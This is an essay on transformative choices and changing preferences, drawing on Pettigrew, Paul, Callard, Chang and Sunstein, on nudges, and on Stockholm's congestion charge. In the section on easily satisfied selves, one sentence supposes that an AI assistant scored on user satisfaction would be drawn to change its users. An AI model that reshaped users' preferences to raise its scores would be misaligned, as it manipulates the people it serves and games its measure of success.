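Police training presumably won't change how much Aneri likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream, but that doesn't give her an outcome whose utility stays the same, because utilities measure the value of whole outcomes. After she joins the police, eating chocolate ice cream means eating it *as an officer*, and she values that whole situation more than she used to. At most, the gap between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, so she can work out how big the later units are but not where the later zero is.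 Knowing the units would be enough if the same people were affected whatever she chose, because moving one person's zero would change both options' totals equally. But Aneri's choice determines which later self exists, so moving the officer's zero changes only the total for police work.

Pettigrew's solution is to match intervals by comparing the *change* in how much Aneri values one outcome with a known gap between her values for two outcomes. Suppose she now rates police work near home at 3 and police work in a remote posting at 1.5, a gap of 1.5. After training, she judges that the value of police work near home has risen by exactly that gap. Its later value is therefore 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 in present units, even if she then rates it 9. A second match fixes another point, which determines the whole scale.

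Aneri could make that judgement only after training, but she needs to make it beforehand. She could ask serving officers how much their view of the job changed, but they may misremember their earlier values, just as former colostomy patients may have misremembered how well they coped.

Yoaav Isaacs's more basic objection is that Pettigrew's model averages across different utility functions when no such average is mathematically defined, as Marcus Arvan reports in his entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). Arvan also reports Paul's view that the values a person has before and after a transformation can't be measured against each other. R. A. Briggs, who raised the question of how to compare the utilities of one person's different selves, points out that any large shift in preferences creates this difficulty, even without a transformative experience.

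Two reference points would make the arithmetic well defined. The remaining dispute is whether the resulting comparison would correspond to anything real. Pettigrew believes it would, because he thinks strength of desire is a real quantity that shows up in how disappointed people are when they miss something and what they will risk to get it. Ordinary experience gives him some support. A former smoker can say that she wants a cigarette far less than she used to, and this seems to mean something. Such comparisons are rough, but that might be enough for Aneri. If the officer's 9 is worth less than 6 in present units, conservation wins at every weight, so she doesn't need to know whether it is worth 4 or 5.

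Measuring utility by gambles may also go wrong for some careers. In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) argues that risk is part of what makes some experiences valuable. Climbers, for example, wouldn't value mountaineering the same way if nothing could go wrong. Similarly, someone who takes a teaching job in a school where many colleagues have become jaded risks becoming jaded too, and if he doesn't, he can be proud of having stayed committed. The standard way to measure how much he values this career is to find what gamble he would exchange for having it *for certain*. But a guarantee that he would stay committed would remove part of what he values. Randell's objection seems right about such cases, though it doesn't show that people can never compare their present and future ratings.

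### Counting only present preferences

Many decision theorists would avoid the scale problem by giving Aneri's present self all the weight. As Villiger explains, Isaacs and Khan hold that standard decision theory uses only the preferences a person has when she chooses. On this view, conservation wins by 7 to 3 in the version where both jobs change her. Her future contentment still counts, but only as much as she cares about it now.

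Two of Pettigrew's pension examples suggest that acting on present preferences that will probably change is sometimes reasonable and sometimes silly. Erik's pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. Fernando's scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He wants this now, but expects that once retired he will prefer to leave the money to his children. It seems silly for Erik to pay because he likes roller coasters now, but quite reasonable for Fernando to sign.

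A defender of present preferences can explain the difference. Erik wants to ride roller coasters because he enjoys them, so he does not want to ride them after he stops enjoying them. Fernando wants the charities to have the money whether or not he later agrees. Parfit similarly said that his youthful wish to be a poet was "not conditional on its own persistence".

Aneri could ask the same question about her dislike of police work. If she dislikes the prospect of feeling frustrated, learning that training would make her content removes her worry. But she may instead dislike the idea of becoming someone who is happy to take orders, and then learning this makes her worry worse. Her 3 could reflect either dislike. It would help her to settle which one she means before choosing any weights, because in the first case the 3 no longer describes anything she should expect.

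### Counting actual preferences at every time

Another alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Briggs, is to give priority to the preferences a person actually has over those she merely would have had, without putting her present preferences ahead of her future ones. Krister Bykvist takes a similar view in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), which Pettigrew says comes closest to his own project. Bykvist considers someone who would prefer to be single if he married and married if he stayed single, and concludes that how a person would have felt about a life he never leads is irrelevant to whether he should lead it.

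Pettigrew's example of Cheragh shows how this helps. She has a novel in mind that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards and make her wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. She would regret either choice, so her goal can't be to avoid regret. But suppose she would rate her life at 5 after writing the novel and at 3 if she never wrote it. Judged by the preferences she would have while living each life, writing is better, even though after succeeding as a novelist she would rate never having written at 6.

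Pettigrew's sum follows the same principle, since it counts only the selves who exist in each life. Unlike Briggs, he allows extra weight for the present self. Without it, Aneri's dislike of police work would count for one year in 41, and almost any job that reshaped her thoroughly enough would score higher than one that merely suited her.

### Future selves as strangers

In a later essay about his book, Pettigrew says he should treat himself as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul objected in 2022 that his method treats future selves as third parties, when a person's future self ought to be fully part of her. Transformative choices are difficult because one's future self can seem like a stranger, and Pettigrew's method seems to assume that she is one.

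Much of Pettigrew's arithmetic still works despite this objection. Aneri can give her later satisfaction some weight without imagining that she is negotiating with anyone. The objection is more serious for his argument about why she should. He says that if one member of a group made the group's decisions using only his own values, the others would have a complaint against him. But if Aneri takes the conservation job, the contented police officer she would have become will never exist, and so can't have a complaint. Her past selves, and the future selves she will have whatever she chooses, are more like group members, but they aren't what makes this choice difficult.

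Parfit's young Russian, who feared that wealth would cost him his socialist ideals, supports Pettigrew's picture of separate selves. In Pettigrew's retelling, the Russian signs a document that will give the land he inherits to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife can cancel the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. Years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally, someone who has been promised something can release the person who made the promise, so Parfit concludes that the middle-aged husband is, in an ethically important sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit had already argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) that weaker psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves can make past commitments less binding.

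The story is weaker evidence than it seems that the husband has become a different person. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged them to untie him. They were right to ignore him, though he was plainly the same man throughout. People sometimes ask for a promise because they expect to change their minds, and the promise would be useless if they could then cancel it. The wife may be bound for that reason, even if her husband is still the same person.

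Rebecca Chan explains more directly how a changed self could be someone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she separates metaphysical identity, which makes someone the same person over time, from practical identity, which consists of things such as core preferences and life goals. A person can lose their practical identity while keeping their metaphysical identity. Chan thinks self-interest depends on practical identity, and she applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to try to believe in God. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a practically different person, the believer's happiness would not benefit the unbeliever, so the Wager fails as an appeal to his self-interest.

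On this view, if Aneri changed enough, she would become another person. The 9 would be that person's good fortune, not a benefit to Aneri that deserves less weight. If Aneri secured it, she would be acting more like a benefactor than like someone looking after her own future. She might still have moral reasons to care, but people don't ordinarily think they ought to give up a life they like to create a stranger who would enjoy a different one.

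Police training probably wouldn't change Aneri that much. She would value conformity more, but she would presumably keep her friends, her memories and most of her plans. Research by Molouki and colleagues (2020), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, built on work by Strohminger and Nichols and found that people regard morality and personality as especially central to who they are. A recruit who became cruel would therefore seem more like a different person than one who became tidy.

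The same research found that people see unwanted changes as more drastic than welcome ones, so "that wouldn't be me" is a less reliable reason for ruling out a future self. When Aneri says it about the contented officer, she may partly mean that she disapproves of the officer.

### Selves that are easy to satisfy

Putting all the weight on future selves favors becoming someone who is easily pleased. With *w* at 0, Aneri's police career beats conservation by 9 to 6, and a course that taught her to rate any job at 10 would beat both. Similarly, an employer judged on staff satisfaction would have an incentive to change the staff instead of the work, and an AI assistant scored on user satisfaction would have an incentive to change its users.

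Pettigrew finds it intolerable that a theory should require someone to change her values when she could have changed her society. He calls this the Stoic objection, and he shows that giving equal weight to her past, present and future selves doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose she lives in an oppressive society that she rates at 2. She could campaign for a better society, which all three selves would rate at 4. Or she could learn to like the society she has, so that her future self rates it at *k* while her past and present selves still rate it at 2. With equal weights, campaigning scores 4 and adapting scores (2 + 2 + *k*)/3, so adapting scores higher if *k* is above 8. If her future self had all the weight, adapting would score higher if *k* were above 4.

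He considers giving no weight to any self whose values are morally impermissible, such as one who has come to approve of the oppression. That deals with the worst cases but not with Aneri's, because valuing conformity is morally permissible.

Pettigrew's main remedy is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from the chooser's present ones. Only values relevant to the decision count, so a future Aneri would lose no weight for disagreeing with her present self about ice cream. The remedy makes it harder for a job to come out ahead just because it would change her values. In another version of the example, Aneri rates police work at 2 now and would rate it at 18 after training, while her rating of conservation stays at 6. Even then, police work comes out ahead only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

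Fernando's pension shows why a future self's weight should depend on values and not only on time. Suppose Fernando now prefers giving to charity by 4 points, and his retired self will prefer keeping the money by *g* points. If his retired self has a fixed weight of 10 per cent because retirement is far away, keeping the money scores higher once *g* is above 36. It seems wrong that his retired self should get his way just by wanting the money intensely enough. Pettigrew says that if the weight falls as *g* rises, the lower weight offsets the stronger preference and Fernando still gives to charity.

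But that happens only if the weight falls fast enough. For example, if the retired self's weight is 1/(1 + *g*) and the present self has the rest, charity wins however large *g* is. If the retired self's weight is instead 1/(1 + √*g*), which falls more slowly, keeping the money wins once *g* is above 16. Someone who relies on this safeguard has to choose how quickly the weight falls, as well as how to measure the distance between two sets of values.

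Favouring nearby values can also protect bad ones. If a recruit looks down on immigrants but would lose that contempt after a few years of working with them, the rule gives less weight to his later self for having improved. Pettigrew could exclude the recruit's present contempt as impermissible, but that exclusion would rest on a moral judgement rather than on the distance between the two sets of values.

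## Learning to love music and working toward unfamiliar values

Aneri has to accept one of her job offers before she finds out how either job will change her. People often acquire new values without making such a large choice. Someone who loves classical music at forty may have found it dull at twenty, and she may not have decided to change on any particular day. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks such a change can be rational because the person works at it gradually and learns what she is working towards as she goes.

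### The music student

Callard's example is a student who takes a music appreciation course because she wants to learn to value classical music. *Aspiration*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes such a student working to stay awake. If a friend asks why she goes, she can't honestly say she loves the music. She could say she wants a good grade, but that leaves out most of what she is trying to do.

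Callard uses "aspiration" to mean working to acquire a value that one does not yet fully grasp. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she contrasts it with two other explanations of how people come to care about new things. The first, that their surroundings shape them, ignores the effort many of them make. The second is that they decide to care, but a student who understood music well enough to decide on that basis would already value it. Callard concludes that people do make themselves into music lovers, through a process more like learning than deciding.

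The student still needs a reason to attend class. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard calls a reason "proleptic" when someone acts on it knowing that the reason is incomplete. Part of the student's reason appeals to what she cares about now, such as her grade or seeming cultured. The rest appeals to the value she hopes to find in music later. A classmate who cared only about the grade could stop listening after the exam. The aspiring student is embarrassed that the grade matters to her and hopes it will eventually stop mattering.

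Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that this makes an ordinary situation mysterious. If the student already partly grasps music's value, that can explain why she takes the class. Perhaps one piece moved her and she wants to hear more. Wolfson adds that Callard's student never seems to *want* to listen to anything. Wolfson's objection seems right about many students, who need no special kind of reason. Callard's account fits better when someone starts with little more than respect for people who love music. In both cases the student has a better basis for choosing than revelation, because she is drawn to music in particular, not just to discovering something new.

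She also doesn't have to commit all at once. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a three-year course would teach her to love music, an outcome she values at 20, and that otherwise it would do nothing for her. The whole course would take time and effort she values at 9, of which the first term accounts for 1. By the end of that term, she would know whether the course was working.

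Committing to all three years: 0.3 × 20 − 9 = −3

Trying a term, then continuing only if it works: 0.3 × (20 − 8) − 1 = 2.6

The course is worth taking if the student can decide in stages whether to continue, but not if she has to commit to all of it at the start. She still has to estimate roughly how valuable loving music would be, but she can revise that estimate as she learns more.

Callard thinks even parenthood is less of a leap than it looks. *Aspiration* explains that prospective parents often spend a long time imagining parenthood and watching other people's children, so the decision to go ahead is part of a longer process. This is a fair description of how many couples prepare, but they can't back out after the birth the way the music student can drop out after a term.

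### Opting, converting and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit was less hopeful about choices that people can't divide up. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from a 1984–85 yearbook, distinguishes three ways of making a life-changing move:

- **Opting** is knowingly making a choice that will change one's core beliefs and desires and that one can't take back. The rejected option lingers afterwards as a standard for judging how one's life has gone. An example is someone gifted enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician.
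- **Converting** also involves knowing that one's life is about to change, but the convert feels that there is no real alternative. Converts typically come to see their old lives as wrong.
- **Drifting** is making a series of small decisions without noticing that together they amount to a big one. People can end up in a career or a marriage this way.

The same outward act can reflect different kinds of decision. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, and Ullmann-Margalit suggests that their decisions may have been closer to opting than to St Paul's kind of conversion.

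Ullmann-Margalit argues that the usual idea of rational choice does not cover opting. Decision theory applies when new evidence changes some of a person's beliefs, because the person can calculate how the rest should change. Opting changes their whole outlook at once, including what they notice and count as evidence. They can't know beforehand what the new outlook will be, and they have only the old one to choose with. Ullmann-Margalit doesn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, because if there is no rational way to opt, they haven't failed to follow one.

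She advises people to avoid opting where possible by taking small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic offered a post in an unfamiliar country can teach there for a term first. Neuroscience News describes similar strategies in more recent decision research, including limiting the harm from a step that is hard to reverse, for example by arranging housing before emigrating.

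However, small steps can also lead people into a life they would have rejected at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether each step towards a transformation could be rational when making the whole change at once would not be. Suppose a student rates her present life at 5 and the life of a full-time musician at 2. Each year of training shifts her tastes a little, so that another year always looks one point better than stopping. She could approve of every step and still end up in the life she first rated at 2.

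She wouldn't notice this in an annual review if she judged only by her tastes at the time. If she wrote down her reasons at the start and reread them each year, she would see how much she had changed, but she would still have to decide whether her old reasons should count. Aneri faced the same question about her present and future selves.

### Changed by an event or by a commitment

Ruth Chang thinks Ullmann-Margalit and Paul have both exaggerated the difficulty. In what she calls an event-based transformative choice, a later event changes the person who made the choice, as military training might change a recruit. Chang argues that such choices pose no special problem for rational choice.

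Chang argues in part that people choose between lives, and how a life feels is only one of the things that matter. Mike May could expect sight to make him less dependent on others, which gave him a rough value to work with even if he couldn't imagine seeing. Chang says that a person whose preferences may change can choose by her present ones, ask what she would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts, or put off the choice and take it in stages.

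A person facing a transformation can still use these methods to reason about the choice, but the methods can give different answers. Aneri's present preferences might favour conservation while a fully informed version of her would favour the police, and she would then need a reason to trust one method over the other. Chang is right that this problem doesn't make reasoning impossible, but she hasn't solved it.

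Chang is more interested in choice-based transformative choices, in which the person changes by committing herself. One of Chang's examples is a wealthy Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her comforts to volunteer in a war zone. Chang thinks the commitment changes the surgeon even before her new life does, because it gives her reasons she didn't have before.

Chang says that commitment can create reasons that settle a choice only when the other reasons don't settle it, most often because the options are **on a par**. This means that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. If having a child and staying childless were exactly equal in value for someone, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having a child the better option. For many people it wouldn't, which suggests that the options are on a par.

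A student for whom music and painting are on a par could therefore commit to music, which would give her more reason to practise. This is a plausible account of how people keep going with long projects. It is less useful to someone who doesn't know what music would be worth to her, because she has to compare the options before she can tell that they are on a par.

### Refining values before acting

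The music student wants to acquire a new value, but she may also be unclear about the values she already has. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, a person should expect to do better by clarifying her values before she chooses.

Their set-up begins with a person who has rated her options only in broad terms. She takes the best one, *A*, and considers splitting it into two versions that she hasn't distinguished before. After reflection she will rate the versions at *u*₁ and *u*₂. She doesn't know these ratings yet, but she has expectations about them. If she chose *A* without specifying a version, she would get the first with probability *q*. The theorem requires the following:

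1. Her present rating of *A* equals the rating she expects it to have after reflection: *U*(*A*) = E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂], where E means the average over everything she might conclude.
2. She thinks the two versions might turn out to differ in value.
3. Both versions are possible, and after reflecting she can choose whichever she prefers.
4. Reflection costs nothing.

The expected value of her best option is then strictly higher after reflection than before, because reflection lets her pick the larger of two different numbers, which is always greater than a weighted average of them.

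Suppose the student rates "a music course" at 6 and staying at home at 5. The course could mean singing in a choir or attending lectures, and if she didn't specify, she would be equally likely to end up in either. She thinks reflection has a 50 per cent chance of leaving both at 6. Otherwise she will discover that one is worth 9 to her and the other 3, though she can't yet say which. The two options average 6 in every case, so the first condition holds.

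Choosing now: 6

Reflecting, then choosing: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5

Reflection is worth 1.5 to her, so she should reflect if she gives up less than that to do so. London and Mohseni also show that, when each further round requires her to give up the same amount but has a smaller expected gain than the last, she should stop once the expected gain is less than what she would give up.

The theorem covers only the refinement of existing values. London and Mohseni explicitly set transformative experiences aside and say they are modelling people who specify more precisely what they already endorse. If the student rates a life full of music at 2 today but expects the course to make her rate it at 8, the first condition fails because her present rating doesn't match the one she expects, so the theorem doesn't apply.

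She could make the figures match by raising her rating to 8 now. But that would mean adopting a preference just because she expects to have it later, and Harman's argument about Stevie's parents shows why that can be a mistake. The condition is reasonable when reflection helps a person apply the same standard more accurately, but when the standard changes, a higher score may not be an improvement.

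Refinement might still give some limited help when values change. London and Mohseni consider someone torn between two values, such as honesty and compassion, who can't say how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. If she looks more closely at her options, she may find one that is best by both values. Aneri could likewise look for a version of police work, perhaps in a community role, that both she and the police officer she would become prefer to conservation. Those two selves would then agree, so she wouldn't need to assign weights to them. But there may be no such job, and the contented conservation officer she might otherwise become could still disagree.

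### When the student cannot turn back

Aspiration works well for the music student partly because she can quit the course, whereas someone who has had an irreversible operation can't reverse it. The student can't undo everything she has learned, since after three years she will listen with a trained ear. But she can stop before she changes much more, and she loses little if the course teaches her nothing.

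She also relies on teachers who already love music. They can tell her what to listen for and reassure her that early boredom is normal. But a cult can also offer patient teachers and gradual steps. Callard holds that nobody can aspire to a bad value, because aspiration is a kind of learning and people can't learn what isn't true. Even if Callard is right, the student can't tell from her own experience whether she is learning to appreciate something good or just being trained to like it. She can look for signs of learning that others can check. If she begins to notice when a melody returns in a different key, for example, someone who dislikes the piece can confirm that she is right. That shows she is hearing more, but not that hearing it is worth three years of evenings. Talking to people who left the course would help her judge that.

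The early grasp matters because it gives the music learner a direction. Callard says that a young adult who sets off for Europe to "find herself" isn't aspiring unless she is looking for something more specific. A person offered an entirely new sense might be in a similar position. She could be curious about it, but she would have no equivalent of the piece of music that first caught the learner's attention.

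Before a sudden change, people can do some of this work by clarifying what they value now and talking to others who have been through something similar. They can also aspire afterwards, as May did when he learned to read ski slopes by sight. Such effort can make a new life much better, but because it comes after the decision, it doesn't show that the decision was right.

Choosing for other people is harder still. Ullmann-Margalit leaves out decisions that people make in an official role and mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Someone in that position can at least help the people affected refine what they already want. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, then discover that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. A go-between could have helped them see this without changing what either valued.

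But nobody can aspire on someone else's behalf. Parents may have an excellent reason for sending a bored child to piano lessons, but the child may not share it and may be going only to avoid an argument. Callard thinks teachers should provide surroundings in which students can do their own searching, rather than implant their own tastes in students or treat them as customers who already know what they want. For the parents, this might mean finding a teacher who loves the piano, letting the child try other instruments, and allowing her to quit. If they were instead choosing a change that no one had yet lived through, they couldn't find her a teacher who already held the value, and she couldn't quit if the change were also irreversible.

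## Laws that change the preferences of those they govern

Parents who send a bored child to piano lessons can watch how she responds and let her stop. A government that changes the rules for millions of people knows much less about each of them, and most of them can't opt out. If living under a law changes what people want, they may come to approve of it even if a different law would have served them better.

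### Better off, as judged by themselves

Much of the debate about such policies concerns nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing the others, for example by making it the default. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging in 2008, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They wanted this standard to stop officials from imposing their own ideas of a good life.

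*'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) divides nudges into three categories. In the simplest, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it. For example, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, and he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. In another, people lack self-control and know it. Ted has tried and failed to give up smoking, and he finally quits because he can't bear the pictures of seriously ill people on cigarette packets. Both men wanted the result beforehand and welcome it afterwards. The "as judged by themselves" standard is hard to apply in the third category, where people have no settled preference or acquire a new one from the nudge, and would be content with whichever policy they got.

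Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about how many people resemble Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said they did. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) objects that even a minor issue would count, and that the question began with a nudge by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

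### Mary's health plan

Sunstein illustrates the difficult category with Mary (not the colour scientist), whose health insurance starts with a default plan. The Bronze plan is cheap but covers less, and she has to pay more of her own bills before the insurance contributes. If Bronze is the default, she prefers it and has no interest in switching. If the default is instead the Gold plan, which costs more and is more generous, she prefers Gold.

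Mary will approve of either default, so officials can't choose between them by asking whether she will approve. Sunstein concludes that officials must investigate her welfare directly, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He thinks the standard still helps, because it rules out any default that people would dislike once they had it.

Some invented figures show what a direct investigation could look like. Bronze costs $3,000 a year and leaves Mary to pay the first $6,000 of her medical bills, while Gold costs $5,500 and leaves her to pay the first $1,000. In a good year she needs $500 of care, and in a bad year she needs $20,000. If one year in five is bad, her average yearly costs are:

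Bronze: 0.8 × 3,500 + 0.2 × 9,000 = $4,600

Gold: 0.8 × 6,000 + 0.2 × 6,500 = $6,100

Gold is the better default for her only if she values protection from a very expensive year at more than $1,500 a year. This calculation doesn't depend on how pleased she would be with the plan she had.

Sugden argues that Sunstein shouldn't even assume that people stay content with what a nudge has led them to choose. He uses another of Sunstein's examples, in which Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses its benefits, but would have refused if the doctor had stressed its risks. Sugden adds that, shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Thomas's judgement depends on how someone presents the choice, so the doctor can't use that judgement to decide how to present it. Similarly, Mary might be happy with Bronze until a large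 bill arrives.

Sunstein could appeal to what Mary would want if she were fully informed and free of bias. Sugden doubts that people have stable preferences of this kind beneath their mistakes. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, likewise says behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options. This is a good reason not to treat Mary's contentment as proof that officials chose the right plan. It is a weaker objection to a direct investigation, since her bills would be the same however anyone described the plans. But the amount she would pay for peace of mind probably does depend on what she has been thinking about, and that amount may settle the choice between Bronze and Gold.

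### Changes that go deeper than a health plan

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, apply that standard to laws and other legal interventions. They connect it to the liberal political tradition, because it gives people the authority to judge how their own lives are going. Deferring to people respects their judgement and may also promote their welfare, if they are uniquely well placed to know whether a choice has made them better off. But Paul and Sunstein argue that the standard gives no unique answer for choices that lead to transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

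Both reasons for deferring to people are weaker in these cases. An official who wants to respect a woman's judgement has to choose between her judgement before the change and her judgement after it. She has also lived only one of the two lives. As with Stevie's parents, her gladness proves little if she would have been glad either way.

Paul and Sunstein think welfare criteria might provide an answer, but they see incommensurability as a serious difficulty. Two goods are incommensurable if they can't be measured on a common scale.

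For example, a country might consider requiring every eighteen-year-old to do a year of national service. Suppose people who serve come to prize companionship, people who don't serve come to prize independence, and both groups are content. If service also made people healthier and less lonely for decades, without harming anything else they valued, officials would have a reason to require it that didn't depend on anyone approving of it later.

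The decision is harder if service improves one good at the expense of the other. On an invented scale, a life that includes service might score 7 for companionship and 4 for independence, while a life without it scores 5 and 8. Service scores higher overall only if companionship gets more than two-thirds of the weight. People who have served might give companionship 80 per cent, which favours service by 6.4 to 5.6. People who haven't served might give it 50 per cent, which favours staying out by 6.5 to 5.5. Each group would conclude that its own policy was right.

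If companionship and independence are incommensurable, there is no correct weight for researchers to find. They could still advise against a policy that did worse on both.

### Asking before and after

In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew responds to an earlier version of Paul and Sunstein's essay and looks for a better test for nudges. He imagines a government that nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting a child. The man bonds with the child and is glad about the nudge, so the nudge passes a test that officials apply only afterwards. But it didn't help him get anything he wanted at the time, and the officials knew it would change what he wanted. Pettigrew's 2021 blog post of the same title, on Open for Debate, adds that even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail could pass such a test.

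One remedy is to require approval both before and after preferences change. This would protect the reluctant man, but not a woman Pettigrew describes. She rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopted, she would rate them at 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it would meet the requirement, even though it would lead her from a life she would have rated at 120 to one she would rate at 12.

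Pettigrew therefore returns to the weighted sums he used for Aneri's career. The reluctant man rates parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. If each person gives three-quarters of the weight to the present self, the totals before the decision are:

Reluctant man: parenthood ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, childlessness 12

Willing woman: parenthood ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, childlessness 120

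The test correctly rules out the nudge for the woman, but it permits the nudge for the man, which Pettigrew initially called illegitimate. To rule that out, the test would have to give the man's present self about 97 per cent of the weight.

Pettigrew adds that officials must use the weights people set for themselves, which he admits are hard to discover. If someone hasn't set any, officials need strong evidence that the weights that person would choose favour the nudge. Without it, he says, they would be abusing their power to shape what citizens want, much as they would by putting party propaganda in schools. This objection is more convincing than the sums, because it explains why a government shouldn't pressure the man into adopting even if he would end up delighted.

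### Stockholm's congestion charge

Approval can rise substantially after a much more modest law takes effect. In a trial from January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the city centre. According to the city's evaluation, about 55 per cent of people in the county thought in autumn 2005 that holding the trial was a bad decision. By April and May 2006, 53 per cent thought it was a good decision and 41 per cent a bad one. City residents narrowly voted to keep the charge that September, and it became permanent in August 2007. By 2011, support in surveys was around 70 per cent.

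Some of this change probably came from learning. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth during the trial, so people who had doubted that a small fee would make a difference could see that it did. Residents voted seven weeks after the trial ended, so they had recently seen the streets with and without the charge.

People also get used to laws. A driver who resented paying in January might hardly have noticed the charge by June, even if it had done nothing for traffic. Habituation could explain much of the later rise to 70 per cent, since the effect on traffic was obvious from the start. Habituation gives officials much less reassurance than learning does, because people can also get used to a useless law.

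Asking people why they changed their minds may not show whether they learned something or their priorities changed. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who worked on Stockholm's congestion charge, said in a 2012 talk that people who had come to support it tended to believe they always had. It would be better to ask residents beforehand what they expect to happen and how much they would mind each result. If their forecasts then changed but their priorities didn't, they probably learned something.

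Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, want officials to rely on preferences that people form by trying things, noticing how they feel about the results and adjusting. In their example, a would-be astronaut keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course. If skipping the gym doesn't upset her, a research job on Earth may suit her better. She could learn this without anyone steering her towards it.

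Fabian and Dold worry that officials who rely on people's approval after the fact could justify manipulation. For example, some researchers recommended smaller cafeteria plates to reduce waste and reported that customers were just as satisfied. But plate size also suggests how much food it is normal to eat, so the smaller plates may have created a bias instead of removing one. The satisfaction scores can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

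### A right to discover who one will become

Stockholm's drivers came to approve of the congestion charge without becoming different people. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that when a choice could change someone that deeply, other people have a duty not to interfere. He claims that everyone has a moral right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become by making a transformative choice.

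One of Akhlaghi's examples is Jill, who has a full scholarship to a distant university. Her childhood sweetheart, Jack, wants to stay in their village and considers trying to stop her from going. Jack can't justify this by appealing to Jill's interests, because he can't know what they will be after university, or whether they should count for more than her present ones. The right avoids that problem because it belongs to Jill as she is when she faces the choice.

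Akhlaghi bases the right on the value of making oneself. Jill can't control who university will turn her into, but she helps make herself that person by choosing to find out. Her right is stronger the more likely the choice is to change her core values, so stopping her from going to university needs a much better reason than stopping her from trying her first cheeseburger. Other considerations can outweigh the right, so nobody may go on a killing spree to discover who they would become.

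Even argument can count as interference. Jack could violate Jill's right by arguing his case too early or too forcefully, or by talking as if he knew what university would be like for her.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, deny that this right exists. They argue that it can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices, and that it would cover many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They also think ignorance is at least as much a problem for Akhlaghi's account as for the views he rejects. That seems right, since Jack would have to judge how much university was likely to change Jill before he could tell how strong her right was. But they agree with Akhlaghi that interference is justified much less often than people usually suppose.

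If Akhlaghi is right, an official who wanted to keep people from emigrating would need a reason strong enough to outweigh their right to find out who they would become abroad. A forecast that they would be content at home wouldn't be enough. Public information could also be a problem if a ministry told childless citizens how parenthood would feel *for them*, because it wouldn't know this.

The right's implications are less clear when a law changes people who never had a choice. Akhlaghi discusses only voluntary experiences and leaves the others for later work. A child whose school switches to teaching in another language may grow up with different friends and loyalties, but nobody interfered with her choice, since she had none. If making oneself is as valuable as Akhlaghi says, it would be strange to excuse the law because it gave her no say. Yet every school changes its pupils, so his argument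 could show at most that officials need a good reason for changing people in this way.

On Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald's view, people have no special right that the official would be overriding. The ordinary objections to coercion and manipulation still apply, and the official should still be less confident than usual that interfering is justified. The two views differ mainly over mild policies that discourage a transformative choice without coercing or deceiving anyone, such as a persuasive campaign against moving abroad. Akhlaghi's right could count against the campaign even if every statement in it was accurate and fair. Without that right, the official would need another reason to object to it.

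### Groups that change their own aims

Officials belong to the society they govern, so a law may also change the aims by which the government later judges it. Sebo and Paul argue in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that groups can go through something like a transformative experience. They write for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, but their argument applies to any group that makes plans.

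A group can have aims even if it has no experiences of its own. It can declare them, or act in ways that make sense only if it has them. Groups also tend to adopt aims that fit what they are already doing. A company that hires someone new or a country that opens its borders may therefore end up with different aims from those it had when it made the decision.

Such a group faces Aneri's question of whether to act only on its current preferences or also give weight to those it expects to have. Sebo and Paul leave the question open but warn that a cautious society may pursue only futures it can already imagine and endorse, while an adventurous one may pursue strange goals that nobody can imagine.

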